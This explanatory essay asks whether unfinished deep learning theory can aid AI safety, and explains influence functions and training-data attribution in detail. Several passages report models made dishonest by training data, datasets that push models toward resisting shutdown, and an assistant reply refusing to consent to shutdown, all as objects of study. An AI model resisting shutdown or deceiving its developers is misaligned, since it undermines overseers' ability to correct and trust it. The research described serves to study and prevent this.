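# What an unfinished theory of deep learning can give AI safety

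## Background: how networks learn and what a theory would predict

Deep learning is the technique behind present-day language models, image generators and many other AI systems. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. No one can fully explain why the technique works as well as it does. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and nobody can predict from a network's design and training data everything it will do once trained.

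A predictive theory of deep learning would let researchers say in advance what a network will learn, given its architecture, data and training procedure. No such theory exists, but some of the people working towards one argue that the work benefits AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, even if nobody finishes it. They argue that the work produces tools, measurements and experimental rules that people can use without the full theory. One example would be a method for estimating which training examples caused a model's unwanted behavior. Judging such tools takes some knowledge of how training works.

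### Weights, loss and gradient steps

The physics course *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts by defining a neural network as a function that depends on parameters, and learning as updating those parameters. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most of the parameters are weights, numbers by which the network multiplies its signals as they pass from layer to layer. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

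The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. To improve the weights, the computer uses the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs fit the examples badly. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

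Suppose a network had only one weight, w, and its loss were L(w) = (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. If w starts at 0, the slope there is −6, so the loss falls as w rises. The computer multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and moves w downhill by that amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. The computer then calculates the slope at the new w and takes another step.

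A real network has one slope for every weight, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Writing θ for all the weights together and η for the learning rate, one gradient step is

θ(next) = θ(now) − η × gradient of the loss at θ(now).

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which makes the path jittery. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare these to see when a model picked up some ability or habit.

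Language models go through this process in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. In fine-tuning, developers run more gradient steps on the pretrained weights, using a much smaller set of examples chosen to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or handle a special subject. Each step can be computed the same way in both stages, but the data and the starting weights are different.

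### The Hessian, and why flat directions cause trouble

The slope of a curve gives the direction of a step. Many tools that trace behaviour back to data also need the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes.

The curve L(w) = ½aw² has slope aw, curvature (second derivative) a, and its lowest point at w = 0. If one training example counts slightly more than before, it adds a small constant slope g. The lowest point moves to where aw + g = 0, which is w = −g/a, so the size of the example's effect on the trained weight is its slope divided by the curvature. With g = 0.1, the weight moves by only 0.05 in a steep valley where a = 2, but by 100 in a shallow one where a = 0.001. If a is zero, the valley is flat and the effect is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

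With many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, replaces the single number a. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes. Instead of dividing by a, we multiply by the inverse of the Hessian. This inverse exists only if the loss curves in every direction.

Even a network with only two weights can have a Hessian with no inverse. This happens if the network uses the weights only through their sum, with loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)². Raising w₁ by one and lowering w₂ by one leaves the loss unchanged, so there is a flat direction. All four entries of the Hessian are 2. The formula for inverting a two-by-two matrix divides by the determinant, which here is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0. The curvature is 4 in the direction where both weights rise equally and 0 in the direction where one rises as much as the other falls. These two curvatures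 are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and a matrix with any zero eigenvalue has no inverse.

Real networks have flat directions by construction. In a common type of network, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out does not change the network's function. *Local properties of neural networks through the lens of layer-wise Hessians* (2025) links clusters of eigenvalues near zero to plateaus, where changing the weights does not change the function's values. Flat directions are also typical. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) cites many studies that found a few large eigenvalues and a vast majority of zeros.

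A trained model may not even be at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spread of Hessian eigenvalues for an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters and found some large negative ones, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. The loss was measured on a public collection of text, and OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, so the result is only indicative. Still, it is a reason for caution about any formula that assumes training has finished at a minimum.

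### What a full theory would deliver, and how far off it is

Some features of training are already predictable. On the curve ½aw², which has curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηa)w. If a is larger than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1 and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on real networks in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which measures the sharpest curvature, climbs during training and then hovers near 2/η without training blowing up, at least when every step uses the full dataset. Anyone who knows the learning rate can therefore predict roughly where the sharpest curvature will settle. Theorists can largely explain why it stops there, but they have no quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why it climbs.

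That is a prediction about one number that summarises billions of weights. A full theory would have to cover the training process, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance. Simon and colleagues hope that it would greatly reduce the need for trial-and-error tuning, give engineers predictive tools for designing datasets, and put safety work on rigorous foundations. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), make a stronger claim about safety. They write that a very complete theory would make certain alignment problems trivial, because developers could rule out some outcomes by knowing only the training data and the optimisation process. They say they are not aiming for a complete theory.

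Nobody is close to a complete theory of deep learning. The best-known regularity is the scaling law, in which loss falls as a power law as engineers add data, computing power or parameters. Engineers use these curves to plan very large training runs, but no theory can reliably derive the exponents in advance for realistic settings. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deep learning has relatively few predictive theories that extrapolate reliably to conditions far from those already studied, and existing theory often fails to predict when a network will generalise, meaning perform well on inputs it did not train on. The November 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* likewise calls the theoretical understanding of large networks incomplete.

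The sympathetic essay *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics* points out that the fundamental laws of deep learning are already known, since engineers wrote them. The update rule is a line of code, and researchers can record every weight at every step. Prediction fails because billions of weights interact with data whose structure nobody has managed to characterise. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, and they concede that building up to language models will be a "heavy lift". Even then, safety researchers might not have what they most want, because most of the problems concern things like scaling exponents, optimisers and curvature. Only those on the structure of natural data and on how to define what a network has learned come near the question of whether a given dataset will make a model dishonest.

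### Two research programmes

Learning mechanics is Simon and colleagues' name for a physics-style study of training. Weights move through a space of possible settings much as bodies move through physical space, with gradients acting as forces. The aim is to predict average, large-scale quantities and check the predictions by experiment. Researchers solve simplified networks exactly, study limits such as infinitely wide layers, and look for simple laws in measurements. In one exact solution, for networks with all the nonlinear steps removed, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. The programme's clearest practical result is a rule for transferring a learning rate tuned on a small model to a large one. Its proponents call it the physics of deep learning, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks,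 to biology. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response, doubts that the applications are significant and notes that the programme does not try to work out which algorithms a particular network has learned. That limit matters for safety because people usually worry about what a particular network will do.

Singular learning theory starts from the flat directions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which learning produces a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single setting. Watanabe showed that the shape of the low-loss region helps determine which solutions this distribution favours. When data is scarce, it can favour a simple solution over a complex one that is slightly more accurate. The local learning coefficient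 measures this kind of complexity. Timaeus, a research group that went public in October 2023, took up the theory for AI safety. It aims to trace structure from the training data, through the geometry of the loss and the course of training, to the algorithms inside the finished model. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a gap in the foundations, which is that most of the theorems concern Bayesian learning, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the Bayesian distribution. Funding for the approach has still grown. In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded Resolution, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* under its first name, Sequent. Resolution also covers other kinds of theory. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from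 Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant is conditional on hiring and computing needs.

### Why safety researchers care what data teaches

Developers shape a model's values by choosing the examples it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the main alignment methods all work by changing the data the model effectively trains on. These methods include fine-tuning on selected demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's preferences between responses to guide the model) and constitutional AI (which trains on feedback based on written principles). But the data does not fully determine what a model learns. Two networks can fit the same examples equally well, compute their answers in different ways, and behave differently on new inputs.

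A training component on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic left it out of the next version, as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports. The business-skills data had looked like ordinary training material. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find more such cases. They collected 6,575 small datasets that read like normal fine-tuning data but push a model towards one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They showed 64 datasets, of varying subtlety, to machine-learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same set. Since the search favoured datasets whose effects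 are hard to foresee, the 63% probably understates how well experts would do on everyday data.

It is also hard to predict how training a model on one value will affect its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how much each model's adherence to 66 values shifted. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the shift, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparisons based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45, which is real progress but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

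What a network learns from a dataset also depends on the network's state when training begins, so a usable prediction has to account for both. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about how the models were meant to behave. Depending on those documents, models could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

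A by-product that helped with any of this would be worth having. Whether it supports the case for theory depends on the answers to three questions:

1. **Does it work without the full theory?** A tool may rest on assumptions that real networks violate, an invertible Hessian for instance, and still give good answers. Only tests on trained networks can settle that.
2. **Does it help safety?** An accurate measurement can leave developers no better at finding harmful data or at preventing a harmful trait.
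3. **Would it have come as cheaply some other way?** Plain experiment is one rival to theory. Another is a language model that simply reads the dataset, and on the test that Ye and colleagues ran, a predictor built on theory would have to beat 86%.

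## The argument that partial theory is worth having

Pieced together from several supporters' writings, the argument for working on a theory that may never be finished has four premises:

1. A predictive theory of deep learning would do a great deal for safety, but nobody can count on getting one.
2. Work towards it yields by-products that people can use in the meantime.
3. Some of those by-products make AI systems safer.
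4. The same people and money, put into something else, would not achieve as much.

The conclusion is that the work deserves funding even if the full theory is never completed. Supporters spend most of their effort defending the first two premises and much less on the fourth. But the conclusion depends on the fourth, because a useful tool doesn't justify funding theory if engineers would have built the tool anyway.

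### Local theories

Simon and colleagues argue for partial theory in response to the objection that language models are too complicated for anyone to explain from first principles. For the near term, they rely on "local theories", which explain small pieces of the training process. They name four areas where these already help: scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters (the numbers engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate), training-data attribution based on the neural tangent kernel, and theory-motivated optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates).

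For example, trying to explain one of the hyperparameter rules led theorists to a new one, and they didn't have to know what the network was learning. Engineers often change the batch size, the number of examples used for each gradient step, and then need a new learning rate. The rule of thumb is to scale both by the same factor, so a learning rate of 0.1 that worked with batches of 256 examples becomes 0.2 with batches of 512. Training then takes half as many steps and follows nearly the same path. Theorists explained this rule by treating the noisy steps of training as an approximation to a continuous random process. Others extended the approach to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, and argued that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. Doubling the batch size would then raise a learning rate of 0.1 to about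 0.14.

The attribution example is odder because it relies on a theory that is wrong about something important. The neural tangent kernel comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed throughout training, whereas real networks develop their features as they train. But an approximation that fails over a whole training run may still be good enough to estimate the effect of a small change in the data.

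Scaling laws are a weaker example, since researchers found them by measurement and still cannot derive their exponents. Whether they belong on the list depends on what counts as theory. In a 2026 interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon described measured relationships between hyperparameters as a "protean version of theory". If such relationships count, theory is plainly useful, because the large labs employ whole teams to find them. But it is then harder to justify funding theorists on top of what the labs already spend.

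Simon and colleagues also expect a less tangible benefit, which is that people in applied fields can ask better questions once a science has identified the right basic objects. They cite atoms, which underlie nearly all other basic science, and electromagnetism, which made optical and radiological instruments possible. They hope theory can do something similar for mechanistic interpretability, for instance by establishing when a network stores a concept as a direction in its internal activity, as many interpretability methods assume. This may matter more than any of the four examples, but it is still a hope, and the physics they cite was much further along than deep learning theory is now.

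### The steam-engine analogy

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who support singular learning theory, start from safety and make the stronger claim that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a model. Because training may favour simple solutions, they worry that a model could respect its developers' values in most cases but not all. They therefore want researchers to learn to "read" the structure inside a trained model and to "write" it by designing patterns in the training data with predictable effects.

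Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer the objection that trial and error has worked so far. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus tells that history at more length in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers had improved steam engines by tinkering, and ran them at ever higher pressures. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. Parliament set up a select committee, which recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. The committee also called for long-term research into what would happen as pressures and temperatures kept rising. Thermodynamics came two to five decades later. Hoogland compares the valves and pressure tests to today's guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities, and he expects that such tests will not be enough as AI systems grow more powerful.

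The history supports the case for partial theory less well than it first seems. The committee's practical fixes needed no thermodynamics and were available decades before it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that deeper theory later became necessary for safety, and that nobody could run a modern nuclear plant safely without nuclear physics. But both examples involve mature theories. Neither the paper nor the talk gives an example of an accident that unfinished thermodynamics prevented. A sceptic could conclude from the same history that practical fixes, such as valves, should be funded first.

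The claim that safety requires understanding is also in tension with the claim that partial understanding is worth having. If safety requires a deep account of how data shapes a model, a shallow one might not make anyone safe. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may be out of reach. If it is, the by-products of the research would have to justify it.

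Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, said in a May 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that his research programme was working on "rigorously founded empirical tools" for studying how structure forms in networks. He was most interested in telling deep structure from shallow. Arithmetic explains many things in the world, so a network that learns from the world may acquire it in a form that is hard to dislodge. The good conduct that developers add by fine-tuning may sit closer to the surface, so in unfamiliar conditions the model could stop behaving well while keeping its abilities. A measurement of depth would warn developers of this. Murfet said it was "hard to say right now" how such a measurement would help with alignment.

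By the time of Hoogland's talk the following year, the programme had specific tools, including the Bayesian influence function, which scores training examples, and susceptibilities, which link parts of a model to kinds of data. This is some evidence for the premise that by-products arrive early. Timaeus has also said that it spread its research across projects that would produce results on different timelines, which is sensible because it does not know how much time it has.

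### A sceptic changes his mind, partly

*Quick Paper Review*, by a safety researcher who writes online as LawrenceC, responded to Simon and colleagues' paper when it came out in April 2026. LawrenceC found the case that some theory will exist more convincing than the case that it will be broad or useful. He found it ironic that such a confident paper pointed to applications that were "so weak". In his view, this research explains what experimenters have already found, and its main use had been to produce more of the same research. The one notable exception he allowed was maximal update parameterization (muP), the rule for carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one, and he doubted that even this had needed the theory. From his conversations with engineers, he also believed that academic theories of this kind had not been useful in practice for large language models. Simon told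 Imbue that muP was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. Both men were repeating what they had heard from industry.

A commenter offered a different defence, that even a disappointing theory is useful because it shows researchers where else to look. Sophisticated theories of the learning process have had great trouble connecting with the most advanced language models, which suggested to the commenter that the complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC replied that researchers had known this since 2016, when an experiment showed that networks can easily fit random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. A theory that ignored the particular task, he said, therefore could not explain why networks do well on real data. He also thought that some simple theory had achieved more than much heavier mathematics. For example,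 toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, had led to interpretability techniques that at least one leading lab uses in production.

A few days later LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought of muP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through very wide networks, which already contained special cases of Yang's main theorem. He came to see this work and related research on how wide two-layer networks train as one tradition. He conceded that at least this tradition in deep learning theory had made cumulative progress and produced testable predictions that practice confirmed. He had been steering mathematically minded newcomers, without much conviction,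 towards superposition or singular learning theory, but would now suggest this tradition first.

LawrenceC's concession was about the field's record, and he kept most of his original verdict. He still considered a strong theory "far from established", meaning one that explains why trained networks generalise, why some architectures work, and which features a network learns. A commenter suggested that singular learning theory already explains generalisation, but a defender of that theory replied that it shows how very large models can generalise well under Bayesian learning, not why networks trained by gradient descent actually do. LawrenceC also continued to call muP the main or only concrete application of theory, and he wrote in the comments that "muP by itself is not relevant to safety". He cited it to answer people who dismiss theory for having no successes at all.

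### Three separate claims

Supporters and critics often talk past each other because the argument runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Parts of a theory are useful on their own.
- Usefulness grows steadily as the theory progresses.
- The parts help safety in particular.

The best supported of these claims is that parts of a theory can be useful on their own. One good example is enough to support it, and even LawrenceC grants one. Simon put the claim modestly in the Imbue interview, saying that organising one area of the subject helps the people who work in that area. In most of the areas organised so far, those people train large models.

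Murfet expects the benefits of theory to arrive unevenly. He said on AXRP that empirical research returns roughly what you put in, while in theory solving one problem can make many others clear at once. Simon hopes that the pockets will widen and join up within the next decade or so, which also suggests that much of the value comes late. If progress comes in jumps, a thin record so far is weaker evidence against the field than LawrenceC's review made it seem. But a half-finished theory may then give much less than half the benefit, and a programme that loses its funding before a jump may leave little behind.

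The claim about safety is the hardest to support with Simon and colleagues' examples. Scaling laws, hyperparameter rules and optimizers mainly help people train stronger models for less. Of the four examples, only data attribution directly concerns why a model behaves as it does. Simon and colleagues themselves place a model's personality and goals under the "psychology" of deep learning, the level of study farthest from their own "physics".

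Theory could even make things worse. Murfet considered that AI progress might stall for lack of some deep insight, which a better theory would then supply. He was inclined to carry on because he judged that capabilities had needed essentially no theory, whereas alignment might be stuck without it. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that the large labs' empirical methods were making real headway on the core problems of alignment while capabilities had stalled. A reader who believes that empirical alignment work is succeeding has less reason to accept the fourth premise than Murfet had in 2024.

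### The bet as an expected value

The fourth premise is a comparison, and a small calculation helps to show what it depends on. Say that a full theory arrives with probability p and is then worth V, including any tools it brings. Otherwise the work leaves only tools worth T, of which a share worth A would have appeared anyway. The expected value of funding the theory is then

pV + (1 − p)(T − A),

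and a funder should compare this with E, the value of spending the same money on experiments.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a full theory has a 5% chance of arriving and would be worth 100, that the partial tools are worth 8, that tools worth 6 would have appeared anyway, and that experiments would yield 7. A supporter who credits the theory with every tool gets

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 5 + 7.6 = 12.6,

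well above 7. With only the extra tools, the sum is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (8 − 6) = 5 + 1.9 = 6.9,

which is just below 7. The theory is equally likely to succeed in both sums and its tools are equally good. The verdict flips because of what would have happened without it.

The narrow margin in the second sum means little, since raising the chance of a full theory from 5% to 5.2% would reverse the result, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The source of the value matters more. If every tool counts, the tools alone are worth 8, and the bet beats experiments even when a full theory is impossible. If only the extra tools count, 5 of the 6.9 comes from the small chance of a full theory. The case for the bet then still rests mostly on that chance, which the argument from by-products was supposed to avoid.

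The same subtraction applies to everything else in the comparison. Labs run many experiments without grants, so if results worth 2 out of the 7 would have appeared anyway, experiments are worth 5 and theory is ahead again. The 100 is also open to question, because AI systems may work out a theory of deep learning whether or not people fund one now. If that halved what the present work adds, the total would fall from 6.9 to 4.4. Simon and colleagues reply that breakthroughs will more likely come from human scientists working with AI, and that people who have to oversee AI systems will want a theory they can understand themselves. The second point is a reason to value human understanding even if AI derives the theory, but it does not show that people must start before AI can help.

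The hardest part to estimate is how much would have appeared without the theory. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* illustrates the problem with the question of which parts of a mobile phone would exist without the theory of relativity. A tool's history can at least narrow the range. If people who didn't know the theory built an equally good tool at about the same time, most of the tool's value would have appeared anyway and should be subtracted. The theory deserves much more of the credit if those people tried for years and failed.

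## Influence functions: estimating what one training example did

Training-data attribution, the item on Simon and colleagues' list closest to safety, scores every training example by how much it contributed to a particular output or behaviour of the model, called the query. If a chatbot flattered its users, for instance, its developers could read the highest-scoring documents and leave the worst of them out of the next training run. The best-known scores come from influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang (2017) applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

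### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to delete it, train the model again and see what changes. The leave-one-out effect of an example z on a query is

(query loss after training without z) − (query loss after training with z).

The query loss is low when the model is likely to produce the queried output. A positive effect therefore means that z supported the behaviour, because the behaviour becomes less likely without z.

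Measuring this takes one retraining per example. Koh and Liang worked with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, so measuring every leave-one-out effect would have taken 55,000 training runs. Language models are trained on far more documents than that, and by 2023 a single pretraining run already cost millions of dollars. Training is also partly random. Two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models, so one retraining per example may not be enough to separate the effect of the missing example from randomness.

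### Deriving the formula

Influence functions replace the deletion with a much smaller change. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose that training has found the weights θ* at which R is lowest. Now give z slightly more weight, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where ε is a small number. Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n deletes z altogether.

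The minimum moves by some shift Δ. At its new position the total slope is zero:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum. Because the Hessian H is the rate at which this gradient changes, moving by Δ takes it from zero to about HΔ. The gradient of z's loss hardly changes over such a short distance, so its value at θ*, written g, will do. That leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and therefore

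Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

For a single weight, this is the slope divided by the curvature, as in the shallow and steep valleys earlier.

The last step carries the shift to the query. If q is the gradient of the query loss, a small move Δ changes that loss by about q · Δ. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

(1/n) × (query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (example gradient) = (1/n) q · H⁻¹g.

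Researchers usually drop the 1/n, which is the same for every example.

The example gradient g points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. It tends to be long when the model fits z badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples often have a lot of influence. The query gradient q points in the direction that raises the loss on the query fastest. If g and q point the same way, a step that improves the model on z also improves it on the query.

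The inverse Hessian corrects this comparison for how easily the weights can move, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. Those points keep the weights from moving far in directions where the loss curves sharply, but a single example can shift them a long way where it curves gently. Koh and Liang showed the correction's effect on a simple classifier that told 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

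A positive q · H⁻¹g means that removing z would raise the query loss, so z supported the behaviour, while a negative value means that z worked against it. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of *adding* weight to z, so a helpful example has a negative score in their paper.

### Removing the 5 from 0, 1 and 5

Take a model that consists of a single number w, trained on the data 0, 1 and 5, where the loss on a data point a is (w − a)²/2. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 2. Its curvature is 1, so the inverse Hessian is 1 as well. The gradient for the 5 is 2 − 5 = −3. With ε = −1/3, the predicted shift is

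Δ = −(−1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1,

so removing the 5 should move w from 2 to 1. But the mean of 0 and 1 is 0.5. The formula gets the direction right and covers only two thirds of the distance.

The estimate is a third too small because it treats the gradient of z's loss as fixed. Removing the 5 also removes a third of the curvature, so w moves farther than estimated. The exact shift is 3ε/(1 + ε), and the influence function keeps only 3ε, the tangent to that curve at ε = 0. The two nearly agree when ε is tiny, but at ε = −1/3 the exact shift is −1.5 and the estimate is −1.

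Using the shift in w to predict the change in a query's loss adds a second error of this kind. For example, if the query is a new data point, 4, its loss at w = 2 is 2 and its gradient is −2. The data point 5 has a score of (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, so removing it should raise the query loss by 6/3 = 2. The actual rise is 4.125. The data point 0 has a score of −4, which predicts that removing it would lower the query loss by 1.33. The actual drop is 1.5. The predicted changes are the wrong size, but their signs and their ranking of the three data points are correct.

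In a large dataset, the formula's error for removing one example nearly vanishes. With 1,000 copies of each number, the formula predicts that removing a single 5 shifts w by −0.001, and the actual shift is −0.0010003. But for removing all 1,000 fives, the formula again predicts that w will be 1, when the true value is 0.5. This error matters because developers rarely want to remove just one document. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) added a second-order correction for groups, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

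Influence functions work well when the model is simple. Koh and Liang compared predicted with actual changes for a linear classifier on the digit images, and the two matched closely. In another test, they trained a linear model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the training data, leaving four, of whom three had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many other children. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. The influence scores made it clear. For one of the misclassified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

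### Making it run on a large model

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store or invert. Researchers therefore compute H⁻¹q once for each query, without computing the inverse itself, and then take its dot product with each example's gradient (multiplying matching entries and adding up the results). Koh and Liang estimated H⁻¹q with a method that improves its answer in small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the process has to start again for every new query.

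**Damping** deals with flat directions by adding a small number λ to every curvature. With λ = 0.1, the curvatures of 4 and 0 in the earlier two-weight example become 4.1 and 0.1, so the inverse exists. The estimated movement in the steep direction hardly changes, but in the flat direction it now depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

Damping does not remove negative curvature unless λ is large, so most recent methods also replace the Hessian with the **Gauss-Newton Hessian**. It treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the weights and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs, which is never negative for the usual losses. It leaves out the curvature of the network itself, which *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cautions may contain useful information.

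**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), originally a method for faster training, approximates the curvature matrix with much smaller ones. It ignores any curvature that links weights in different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the input's activity times the gradient at the output. Each entry in the curvature matrix is an average of the product of two such weight gradients. K-FAC approximates this by averaging the products of input activities and the products of output gradients separately, then multiplying the two averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, but the two smaller matrices have 17 million in total and can be inverted separately.

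The replacement is exact only if inputs and output gradients are independent. Suppose that a single input and the gradient at its output are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The average of the squared products is 8, while the product of the average squares is 2 × 2 = 4, so K-FAC would underestimate the curvature by half. **EK-FAC**, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, so it would recover the 8 here. It still ignores links between layers. The correction may matter little in practice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that the two versions ranked training sentences almost identically in a GPT-2-type model, with correlations of at least 0.97.

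Even if the inverse takes little compute, influence functions need the gradient of every training example. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. **Random projection** makes the gradients small enough to store, so this only has to be done once. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the dot products between the shortened gradients will probably be close to the originals. In tests on an image classifier and a language model, *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) found that large errors from projection were exponentially rarer than small ones.

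**Gradient similarity** takes the least compute. It ignores curvature and compares the example's gradient directly with the query's. This counts steep and shallow directions equally, which is the mistake that made every 7 look helpful.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, took a different route to a similar formula. They turned the network into logistic regression, a linear classifier for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out estimate. The method has five steps:

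1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, so that each example's gradient takes the place of its input. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation, with its fixed internal features.
2. Shorten the gradients by random projection.
3. Apply the estimate for logistic regression. The full version has a denominator that corrects the sort of error that gave 1 instead of 0.5 above. Park and colleagues found that it made little difference and dropped it, along with some of the weighting in the curvature.
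4. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, which smooths out the randomness of training.
5. Set small scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few examples.

TRAK's developers tested its scores by picking 100 random halves of a training set and training five models on each. For each half, they added up the scores of its examples, then compared the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the models' actual outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to the results of thousands of retrainings, and on average needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The influence functions available at the time did much worse.

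Those tests used image classifiers and a small language model fine-tuned for a classification task. Averaging over several models is practical in those settings, but for a large language model each additional one would require another pretraining run. Park and colleagues suggest using checkpoints from a single run instead. They also point out that their formula for one model matches an influence function computed with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, so the two approaches share most of their weaknesses.

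### The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC on four language models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

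To avoid a full pass over the data for every query, the researchers first tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. That filter would miss any influence between texts that covered the same theme in different words. As an alternative, they compressed the queries so that hundreds fitted in memory at once, then compared each training gradient with all of them in a single pass. They scanned at least 10 million sequences this way, still only part of the training data.

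In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with this reply, such as a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, and the next described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise at a more abstract level, and that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar material rather than from sophisticated planning.

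The conclusion about planning calls for caution because the reply came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. At best, the scores show which texts made a model able to produce such a reply, not why the assistant gave it.

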